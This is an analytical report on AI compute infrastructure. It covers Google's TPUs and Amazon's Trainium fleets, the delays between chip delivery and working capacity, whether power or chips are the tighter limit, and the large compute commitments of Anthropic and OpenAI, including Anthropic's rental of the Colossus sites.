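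Developers also have to make their software run well on an unfamiliar chip. In 2025, Anthropic assigned dozens of engineers to work with Amazon's staff on getting more than a million Trainium chips running. That is a small expense for a lab that spends billions of dollars a year on compute, but it would be a large one for most other companies. One software firm gave up on Trainium even with Amazon's help. Joe Fioti, who runs the software company Luminal, generated images faster and more cheaply on a Trainium2 than on a comparable Nvidia chip, but said that reaching that performance was very hard.

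Amazon is trying to make it easier to switch to its Trainium chips. According to Amazon (2026), its TorchNeuron tool runs programs written in PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use, on Trainium without any rewriting. Amazon has also agreed to pay $7.5 billion for most of the technology and staff of Decart AI, a startup whose work should help more models run on Amazon's chips. If these efforts succeed, smaller customers will benefit most, since Anthropic has already done the hard work of adapting its own models.

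### The two fleets and Project Rainier

Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents of computing capacity at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of that (range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Most of the remaining million or so was in Nvidia chips, so even Google, the most successful company at designing chips for its own use, is still a large Nvidia customer.

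Amazon owned about half as much, perhaps 2.5 million H100e, and relied more on Nvidia. Its 1.4 million Trainium2 chips are equivalent to about 0.9 million H100e. Its older chips add little because each has about 30% of a Trainium2's rated speed.

Google's fleet has grown quickly since then. In the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 3 million H100e of TPUs, equal to three-quarters of the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. Some of those chips have gone to other companies' data centres.

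Amazon put most of its Trainium2 chips into Project Rainier, its data centres for Anthropic. The largest site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, had nearly 500,000 of them by October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 714,000 by late December and that a second site, in Madison, Mississippi, had about 320,000. Amazon has confirmed the chip type only for New Carlisle. If both estimates are right, the two sites had a combined capacity of about 680,000 H100e and held nearly three quarters of Amazon's installed Trainium2 chips.

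The arrangement let Amazon fill its first large Trainium2 sites without persuading thousands of cloud customers to adapt their software. Anthropic got a great deal of capacity without waiting for Nvidia's chips, and it had the engineers to use it. But Amazon became dependent on one lab. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2 and needed far more of the chips than Amazon's own services did. Infobae reports that Amazon's chip business still depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, although Pinterest, Uber and Nasdaq have become customers too.

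### Results for the third quarter of 2026

The table combines figures from ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026), TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), Amazon's results and Wallstreetcn's account of Amazon's earnings call. Alphabet is Google's parent company.

| | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | $30.7bn, up 103% in a year | $46.0bn, up 39% in a year |
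| Capital spending in the quarter | $51.4bn | $75.9bn |
| Capital spending planned for 2026 | $195–205bn | about $220bn |
| Free cash flow | −$9.1bn in the quarter | −$42.4bn over 12 months |

Alphabet doesn't publish its revenue from TPUs. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, called sales of TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the division's growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). He also said that ordinary cloud services brought in the vast majority of revenue, so TPU sales explain only part of the doubling in Google Cloud's revenue.

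Amazon said in July that its chip business had annualized revenue of more than $25 billion, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). Jassy has also described it as a $50 billion business, but that is what Amazon would earn if it sold its chips outright, including those its own cloud uses. Both figures appear to include Graviton, an ordinary server processor, so they overstate the size of the Trainium business.

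Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 570,000 in the quarter. That count includes chips bought from Nvidia. If they were all Trainium2s, they would add about 370,000 H100e, and if they were all GB200s, about 1.4 million. The count is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power Amazon added unless the mix of chips is known.

Cheaper chips haven't reduced either company's spending, and both expect it to rise significantly again in 2027. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has signed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including for chips, servers and electricity. The companies seem to be using the savings to build more capacity.

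### How much of Google's compute reaches DeepMind

Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside customers such as Anthropic use part of that half, and the rest runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's other products, including the systems that choose advertisements and recommend videos.

DeepMind's total therefore depends on two quantities that Google hasn't published:

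DeepMind's share = 50% − other internal uses + Gemini's use within the cloud half

For example, if other internal uses take 15% of the total and Gemini takes 10% through the cloud business, DeepMind's share is 45%. Epoch AI guesses that other internal uses take more than Gemini does through the cloud business, which would put DeepMind slightly below half.

Because chips take time to install, probably about 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If DeepMind had 45% of that, it had 1.8 million, close to OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million. So although Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, it isn't clear that DeepMind had more than OpenAI.

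Google could give DeepMind more chips, but other parts of the company would lose income. Google Cloud's operating profit reached $11.1 billion in the third quarter, triple that of a year earlier, and the company has a $567.7 billion backlog of contracted revenue. Google can't take chips back from customers who have paid for them, but it can keep the capacity for itself when a contract ends. A lab that rents its chips can't do that, so DeepMind's position is probably more secure than its current share suggests.

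### Selling chips to rivals

Anthropic is the most important outside customer for TPUs, and its Claude models compete directly with Gemini. In October 2025, Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million TPUs, with more than 1 GW of capacity coming online in 2026. It later agreed to take about 3.5 GW more from 2027. If these figures refer to IT power and all the chips are TPUv7s, 1 GW is about 1.4 million H100e and 3.5 GW is about 4.9 million. The second agreement alone would then give Anthropic about as much computing power as Google owned at the end of 2025. Newer TPUs would provide more.

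*AI: Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic had linked about $400 billion of its compute commitments to TPUs by October 2026. In the same week, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud company other than Google to offer them. Google has also signed a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which it holds a minority stake.

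Google first rented out TPUs in its own cloud. It started selling them for use in other companies' buildings only in 2026, as Ghoshal (2026) reported in July in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. It now also designs versions for outside buyers. The 8tx, one of the TPUs it announced in November, encrypts data while processing it, for government agencies and regulated industries, according to The Indian Express' *Google unveils new AI chip variants as cloud demand surges*.

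Amazon intends to sell Trainium outside its own cloud from late 2027. Jassy told investors that selling a chip brings in revenue immediately, but renting it out brings in more over its five- or six-year working life. When TSMC limits the number of chips, each one sold is one fewer to rent, and Amazon expects to review the balance about once a year. Selling also ties up cash. Reuters' *Google's Nvidia chip challenge boosts cloud sales, crimps cash flow* reports that Google has to pay for TPU systems well before customers pay for them.

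Both companies also own shares in Anthropic, so they benefit when it grows. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its Anthropic investment, not far below the $11.4 billion its whole cloud business earned. But in the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, a loss that CNBC attributed to its stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic.

Google may also have other reasons to supply a competitor. Larger orders spread design costs over more chips and make Google a more important customer for TSMC and the memory makers. If Google refused to sell, Anthropic could get some of the capacity from Amazon, Nvidia or AMD, so Google would lose the income without stopping its rival. This argument is weaker during a shortage, because Anthropic couldn't easily replace several gigawatts. Google is therefore giving its rival an advantage, and seems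 to have decided that the money and the shares are worth it.

A lab that uses TPUs pays more for them than Google does, because its price includes Google's profit as well as Broadcom's. If Google sold a TPUv7 at a 50% margin, the price would be $24,000, or about $10,300 per H100e. The lab would save 30% per H100e compared with a GB200, while Google saves 65%. Jeremy Saltzberg, an investment officer at Check Capital, told Reuters he had no reason to expect Google's margins to differ significantly from Nvidia's. At a 75% margin, a TPUv7 would cost $48,000, or about $20,600 per H100e. The lab would then pay more per H100e than it would for a GB200, and its main gain would be a second source of supply.

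Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of its suppliers are also its competitors. Google could favour DeepMind when chips run short, or raise its prices when a contract ends. It also learns much about Anthropic's plans from its orders. Contracts limit what Google can do for now, and treating Anthropic badly would reduce the value of Google's own shares and worry other cloud customers. The danger is greater at renewal, because by then Anthropic may have designed several generations of models around TPUs, and moving them to other chips would take time. Anthropic reduces that risk by also using chips from Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, but its TPU commitments are too large for the others to replace quickly.

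### Microsoft, Meta and the labs

Microsoft and Meta also design AI chips, called Maia and MTIA, but Epoch AI says the two companies make far fewer than Google and Amazon and leaves them out of its totals. Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024, compared with Google's $7 to $7.5 billion. At $2,700 each, the price Google paid for its small v5e chip, Meta's spending would have bought about 366,000 chips, with the combined peak speed of only about 73,000 H100s. By the end of 2025, Meta owned other companies' chips equivalent to around 2.3 million H100s. MTIA can still be worthwhile for Meta because using a simple chip to recommend posts and advertisements frees Nvidia chips for other work.

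| Designer and chip | Evidence of volume |
|---|---|
| Google, TPU | About 800,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon, Trainium2 | 1.4 million installed by early 2026 |
| Meta, MTIA | $987 million spent with Broadcom in 2024 |
| Microsoft, Maia | Far fewer chips than Google or Amazon |
| OpenAI, Jalapeño | First measured results in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Building a design team |

The two labs have a stronger reason to design chips than their current volumes suggest. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 750,000 TPUv7s, several times the number needed to recoup the cost of a $2 billion design. A lab also knows exactly which models its chips will run. Google's experience suggests that a lab working with a company like Broadcom could get computing power for perhaps half what Nvidia charges, if its design were equally good.

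That condition is hard to meet with a first chip. Google has built many generations of TPU, and Amazon needed dozens of Anthropic's engineers to get Trainium2 working well at scale. Anthropic is only now building its chip team, so its own chips are unlikely to make much difference to its supply for several years. To make them, it will have to compete with Nvidia, Google and Amazon for TSMC capacity and memory.

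## How long does it take to turn delivered chips into working capacity?

Chip companies usually record a sale when they deliver the hardware, which may be weeks or months before a lab can use it. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months from delivery to the first revenue. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI. These times assume that a building with power is ready, and the delay can last years if it isn't.

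### From delivery to the first paid hour

Epoch AI points out that Nvidia or Broadcom may book revenue when it delivers chips to a server maker, before a cloud company has received anything. The server maker assembles the chips into servers and racks, tests them and ships them to the data centre. A full rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

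Technicians then connect each rack to power, cooling and the network. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air can't carry away that much heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to chillers outside. The power supply also has to handle sudden swings in an AI data centre's load, which can exceed half its rated capacity within a second. Engineers test the whole system under load before a customer starts paying for it.

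Faults during installation can delay deployment across the industry. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months, although the cloud companies already had the servers. Epoch AI knows of no similar problem with the later GB300.

New buildings take longer to fill. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, unless it has better evidence, to allow for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Parekh reports that Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, now ships prefabricated units that its chief executive says halve the usual installation time.

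Parekh describes a data centre in Louisiana that will supply Anthropic with 245 megawatts of usable compute. Opening it a month early could bring in an extra $1.3 billion in revenue, while leasing the chips might cost about $200 million a month. The revenue estimate assumes every chip serves paying customers. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so the immediate gain would probably be much smaller.

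### What the lag does to the world total

According to Epoch AI, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two.

The lag matters this much because the stock is growing so quickly. If the stock grows by a factor of g each year and installation takes t years, then:

share of sold compute that is running = 1 ÷ g^t

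The stock roughly tripled in 2025. With g = 3, a three-month lag leaves 76% of the compute running and a six-month lag leaves 58%, close to Epoch's figures. If the stock had doubled instead, a three-month lag would have left 84% running. With the stock still tripling, cutting the lag from three months to one would raise the running share from 76% to 91%, a one-time gain of a fifth in working compute without making more chips.

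The lag also affects estimates of the labs' share of total compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is 22% of a 16 million total but 30% of a 12 million total. Epoch's more recent model assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. It estimates that Google has 3.4 million H100e running, below the roughly 4 million Epoch estimated in May.

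Epoch says that detailed evidence on these lags is lacking, and using a single typical lag can mislead. In its extreme example, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. If the stock grew from 6.7 million to 20 million chips over that year, applying a one-year lag to every chip would give 6.7 million running. The actual number would be about 11 million, because a third of the new chips would already be working.

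### What has to be ready before the chips arrive

In August 2025, CoreWeave said its main supply constraint was "powered shells", meaning finished buildings with an electricity supply, followed by the grid, GPUs and transformers (StatementDog, *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2025). The company had nearly 470 MW of active power and 2.2 GW under contract (MarketBeat, *CoreWeave Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). Three months later, it lowered its revenue forecast for the year because another company was late finishing a data centre, Fortune (2025) reported. CoreWeave passed 1 GW of active power in early 2026 (CoreWeave, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

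A developer first needs land and permits, and then usually a grid connection. The grid operator simulates how the new site would affect power flows at peak demand and estimates the cost of any upgrades. If the developer accepts the cost, the utility builds the upgrades. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes how speculative requests slow this first-come, first-served process. When one project drops out, the operator may have to redo its studies of the projects behind it. In October 2025, data centres totalling 143.5 GW were seeking connections to the main Texas grid, whose record demand was 85.9 GW. Power plants join a similar queue, where the median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months by 2023.

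Getting equipment can take as long as the paperwork. The table combines figures from Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio* and *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026).

| Item | Time now | Earlier norm |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre construction | 2–3 years | – |
| High-voltage line or substation | About twice as long as a data centre | – |
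| Power transformer | 2–4 years | 6–12 months |
| Gas turbine | 3–4 years | About 18 months |
| New gas power plant | At least 4 years | About 2 years |

These times overlap, so the slowest item determines when the site opens. A transformer ordered on the first day of a two-year project may arrive two years after the building is finished. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say that utilities sometimes promise power for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

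Developers can avoid the queue in two main ways. They can buy a site that already has a grid connection, such as a former aluminium smelter or a bitcoin mine. They can also generate electricity on site, which the industry calls "behind-the-meter" power. xAI's Memphis data centre could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines.

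### How long named sites have taken

That Memphis site, Colossus 1, is the best-known example of fast construction. xAI reportedly built it in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years. The company used an existing factory building and didn't wait for a grid connection, so few other projects could match that time.

| Site and main user | Build time or expected opening |
|---|---|
| Colossus 1, xAI at first | First 100,000 chips reportedly in 122 days, running by September 2024; next 100,000 by February 2025 |
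| Colossus 2, xAI | First 110,000 chips by October 2025; next 110,000 by April 2026 |
| Abilene, Texas, OpenAI | About two years from the start of construction to a planned 1.2 GW |
| St. Francisville, Louisiana, Anthropic | Launched in October 2026; first compute expected in the second quarter of 2027 |
| Hyperion, Meta | First phase expected in January 2028 |

The dates for the later phases of both Colossus sites are Epoch AI's estimates, and the Hyperion date comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The large sites that Epoch tracks take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

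Reports of delays became more common in 2026. In April, Tangermann cited reporting by Bloomberg and the technology writer Ed Zitron that companies were delaying or cancelling roughly half of the US data centres due to open, amid shortages of electrical components. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think headlines about delays are often overblown.

Reports of widespread delays and of rapid construction could both be right. A count of delayed projects gives a small speculative site the same weight as Abilene, and a short delay the same weight as a cancellation. Measured in gigawatts, construction has been very fast. The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites, whose combined capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026. Particular sites could still face serious delays, which can matter a great deal to a lab that planned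 its next model around one of them.

### Committed and online capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic

The table compares online capacity with the commitments and plans the two labs had announced or reported within a few months of each date. OpenAI's online figures up to 2025 are its own, while Anthropic's 2025 figure and the 30 GW plan come from OpenAI's April 2026 memo to investors.

| End of year | OpenAI online | OpenAI committed or planned | Anthropic online | Anthropic committed |
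|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 10 GW in the US by 2029 | – | – |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 30 GW by 2030, with just over 8 GW identified | 1.4 GW | Over 1 GW of TPUs for 2026 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 5–6 GW | 30 GW by 2030 | 3–6 GW | About 15 GW |
| 2027 (forecast) | "Low double-digit" GW | – | 7–9.5 GW | – |

The 2026 forecast for OpenAI comes from third parties cited by Epoch AI, and the 2027 forecast is OpenAI's own. For Anthropic, the low end of each range comes from OpenAI's memo. The third parties cited by Epoch AI expect 5 to 6 GW in 2026, and Measured AI, a newsletter about AI construction, projects 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and over 15 GW in 2028. Parekh reports both the Measured AI projection and the 15 GW of commitments.

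Anthropic's known deals allow a rough check on 2026. Google planned to bring more than 1 GW of TPUs online for Anthropic that year, and Amazon was aiming for 1 GW of Trainium. Colossus 1, which Anthropic began renting in May, needs about 0.35 GW of IT power for its 230,000 chips. With the 1.4 GW Anthropic started with, the total is about 3.8 GW, near the top of OpenAI's range. To reach 5 GW, Anthropic would need more than another gigawatt from Colossus 2, CoreWeave and its other suppliers. That is possible, but only if Google and Amazon also deliver on time.

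A contract may also start slowly. Meta's $14.2 billion agreement with CoreWeave averages about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch calculates from CoreWeave's customer disclosures that Meta was paying at most a third of that rate in early 2026.

### Why headline gigawatts mislead

The Louisiana site draws 330 megawatts of facility power to supply 245 megawatts of IT power, the share that runs the computing equipment, so a news report could accurately give either number. Facility power is typically 20 to 50% higher than IT power, according to Epoch AI. A gigawatt of IT power can run GB200s equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. If the gigawatt is facility power, with the same overhead as in Louisiana, the figure falls to about 890,000.

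The cost per gigawatt also depends on whether the figure measures server power or facility power. Epoch estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Applying the higher price to facility power would overstate the cost by almost half.

Announcements often count capacity that nobody has ordered. AMD's agreement with Anthropic is for "up to" 2 GW. OpenAI had identified just over a quarter of its planned 30 GW when it wrote the memo. The developer of the Louisiana site hopes to expand it to a gigawatt but has started with a third of that.

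Even a real project may take years to reach its advertised size. The IEA expects its 93 sites to reach about 50 GW when complete, nearly three times their capacity in September 2026. Some will end up smaller than planned. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene site, cut its plans for another Texas campus from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Companies also define "operational" differently. Some call a site operational when it is drawing power, while others wait until its chips are available for use.

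Dollar commitments are also hard to convert into working capacity. Anthropic's IPO filing describes spending that continues until 2045 but redacts the total, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't work out how much capacity the spending pays for in any given year.

### Is power or chip supply the tighter limit?

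*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on expanding US compute. The IEA's World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, gives this view some support. It found that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can currently supply, and the IEA expects some never to be built. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) concluded from the outlook that the bottleneck was power grids and not AI chips.

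That goes further than the IEA. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) quotes the agency as naming advanced packaging, memory chips and power equipment as bottlenecks. The IEA expects all three bottlenecks to last for years and has moderated its forecast of data centre electricity use because of them.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that the US grid is under strain, estimating that it gains barely 15 GW of dependable capacity a year and will run out of spare capacity by 2027. But they think developers can largely avoid the problem by generating their own power. They forecast that US data centre additions will rise from 21 GW in 2026 to 84 GW in 2030, with well over half of new sites from 2028 using on-site power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also includes a December 2025 argument that power is less of a bottleneck than most people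 think.

The economic case for this view is strong. Parekh cites an energy analyst's estimate that a commercial AI data centre could pay $5,631 per megawatt-hour, over 100 times the typical wholesale price, and still earn a return. Labs can therefore afford inefficient generators that arrive sooner. Some operators have also accepted less reliable power, which makes on-site generation cheaper. Meta aims for only 99% uptime at many of its newer AI data centres, which have no backup generators.

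The existing grid could also supply more data centres if they used less power at peak times. Mother Jones (2025) reported a Duke University study which found that cutting annual use by 0.5% could make room for nearly 100 GW of new demand. Anthropic has promised to reduce its use at peaks, but utilities would have to agree to connect sites on those terms.

The IEA is much more doubtful about on-site gas. It calculates that a data centre needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Turbines are also scarce. Satellite images showed that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of planned US projects. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reply that fuel cells and gas engines from smaller manufacturers have made the turbine shortage easier to overcome than many feared.

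The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the market for on-site power equipment to exceed 50 GW a year by 2029. These forecasts are far enough apart to test with satellite images. If Ontiveros and colleagues are right, the images should show tens of gigawatts of on-site plants under construction by the end of 2027.

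A rough calculation suggests there was enough power for the chips available in 2026. Chip companies sold a little over 10 million H100e worldwide in the first half of the year. If each needed as much power as a GB200 does per H100e, plus the overhead of the Louisiana site, they would require about 11 GW, or 22 GW for a full year of sales at the same rate. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States alone to add 21 GW in 2026, although some of that will go to ordinary servers. Chips, and memory in particular, were therefore probably the tighter limit overall, even though many sites were waiting for power.

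Chip sales also suggest that power isn't the main limit. Nvidia's data centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October. If power were the main limit, unused chips would pile up and customers would eventually stop ordering more. Sales would be slow to show this, as Epoch notes, because customers may keep buying chips they can't yet install to secure their place in the queue. Counts of chips in storage and of finished buildings waiting for chips would settle the question sooner, but nobody publishes either.

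The resale price of old chips would be another useful sign. Replacing H100s with GB200s yields about 75% more compute from the same electricity. If power became the tighter limit, operators would remove working H100s to make room, and the price of used ones would fall. Rental prices can't show this, because they cover both the chip and its place in a powered building.

TSMC's new 3 nm fabs start production from 2027, and the IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of that year. If chip supply then improves while the US grid has no spare capacity, how many of the new chips American data centres can run will depend largely on how much power they generate on site.

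## How do labs that own few chips secure capacity?

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but it spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). The two labs get capacity by promising to pay for it, often years ahead. Other companies then use those promises to borrow money for the chips and buildings.

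### Four kinds of agreement

The simplest way is to rent chips from a cloud provider. The lab promises to spend a minimum amount over several years, and a company like Google or Amazon supplies chips in its own data centres. These contracts are usually take-or-pay, so a lab that uses less than it promised still owes the full minimum. Anthropic, for example, must pay Google and Amazon for any shortfall. But Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that payment is due only as the capacity arrives. If a data centre opens late, the lab doesn't pay for that compute while it waits.

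A lab can also reserve a dedicated site. Anthropic calls its version Anthropic Direct. Partners supply the land, power and staff, and Anthropic commits to the building first and chooses the chips later. This order suits Anthropic because buildings take longer to get than chips, and its models can run on four families of chips. However, some of these agreements last 20 years, which will span several generations of chips. They also raise prices every year and don't cap the fuel costs that Anthropic must cover. One such deal, with Riot Platforms, costs $9.1 billion over its term, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO*.

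The chips in a dedicated site are often leased separately, typically for five years. Finally, a lab can rent capacity that is already running, under a contract that either side can cancel at short notice. This is the fastest way to get compute, and Anthropic pays considerably more for it.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, in its filing of 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expects $70.7 billion to fall due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

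The table shows the largest commitments. Most figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

| Partner | Amount | Term | How it could end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161bn | Five years per lease | Default by either side |
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
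| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice from either side, starting in early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | From November 2026 | Serious breach by Microsoft |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | To 2033 | Nscale fails to raise the money |
| Lambda | $41.3bn | To 2034 | Anthropic may already end $34.9bn of it |

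News reports before November gave several lower totals because they measured different things. In September, Reuters reported $518 billion, based on a confidential draft of the prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* divides that figure among only six partners: $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. The total leaves out Nscale and Lambda, and Anthropic later enlarged its agreements with Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

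When Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, the table of contractual obligations was still blank, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Journalists and analysts added up the contracts themselves and got about $800 billion. MarketWatch's total of $807 billion included both firm commitments and spending that might never happen, according to IBTimes UK. Fortune's estimate was lower, at $542 to $567 billion. It added $417 billion of agreements to the $125 to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to spend on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031.

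Anthropic filled in the table on 2 November, with commitments totaling $895.4 billion. That is the most complete of these figures, but it excludes $150 to $175 billion of expected payments under agreements with no fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is not firm, because it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier finding finance, a site or regulatory approval. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that conditional amount by September 2027. The SpaceX rental alone will cost about $12 billion for the last four months of that year, after both sides have gained the right to end the deal. Anthropic must therefore be counting much of that rental as firm or leaving it out of the total.

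Even firm commitments may change. Corey Quinn, an economist at the cloud-spending company Duckbill, told CNBC that Anthropic would almost certainly renegotiate its ten-year agreement with Amazon long before it ended, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO*. Most cloud contracts last five years or less.

Anthropic's revenue will have to grow a lot to cover these payments. After the first year, they average about $117 billion a year through 2030, or 1.7 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic expects revenue of $190 to $200 billion in 2028, according to CNA's *Anthropic to rent AI computing power from Nscale for $45 billion*. That would cover the contracts, but if revenue only doubles, the compute payments will take most of it.

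### OpenAI's contracts and Stargate

OpenAI's contracts are harder to compare because announcements and press reports include the size of its deals but rarely who can cancel them. The cloud contracts below date from 2025, and their terms may have changed since.

| Partner | What OpenAI agreed to | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300bn of cloud capacity, as The Wall Street Journal reported | About five years from 2027 |
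| Microsoft | $250bn of cloud services | Announced in October 2025 without an end date |
| Amazon | $38bn of cloud services | Seven years from November 2025 |
| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4bn of cloud services | Three agreements in 2025 |
| AMD | 6 GW of chips | In stages, announced in October 2025 |
| SB Energy | Leases on nine buildings in Ohio | 20 years, announced in August 2026 |

The four cloud contracts total about $610 billion, while Anthropic has committed at least $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. But Anthropic has far more than that in chip leases and other agreements, so these figures don't show which lab has promised more overall.

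Stargate, which OpenAI announced in January 2025 as a $500 billion plan for data centres, overlaps with these contracts. SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX were to share the cost, but in practice separate companies have paid for the sites. Crusoe developed the first one, in Abilene, Texas, and Oracle supplies its compute to OpenAI. SB Energy is responsible for the Ohio buildings, where Nvidia guarantees OpenAI's rent. The $500 billion is therefore a spending target for many companies, and adding it to OpenAI's contract with Oracle would count some of the same buildings twice.

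Most of this capacity is still unbuilt. In April 2026 OpenAI had identified only about a quarter of its planned 30 GW.

### How Anthropic came to rent Colossus

xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own model, Grok, according to Glitchwire. In May 2026, when Anthropic was short of compute, it agreed to rent the whole site from SpaceX, xAI's new owner. Traders Union's *Anthropic secures SpaceX compute deal ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic expected to have the chips within a month and immediately doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code.

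Building a new data centre would have taken years. According to IDC (2026), SpaceX could offer more Nvidia chips at a single site than the neoclouds could, with power and networking already running.

The arrangement soon grew to include Colossus 2. SpaceX's prospectus described payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company as expecting to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

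SpaceX has also come to depend on the rent. One unnamed customer paid it $5.03 billion in the third quarter, more than a third of SpaceX's revenue, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that this payment closely matches the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute that quarter, though neither company has connected the two figures.

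Renting out capacity is probably very profitable for SpaceX, but the rent would take much longer than a month to pay for the hardware. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* suggests that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month, based on a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first parts of Colossus 2. At that cost, a month's rent of $1.25 billion would pay for about 460 megawatts. But the construction cost must exclude the chips, since Epoch AI estimates that a complete AI data centre costs about $30 million per megawatt.

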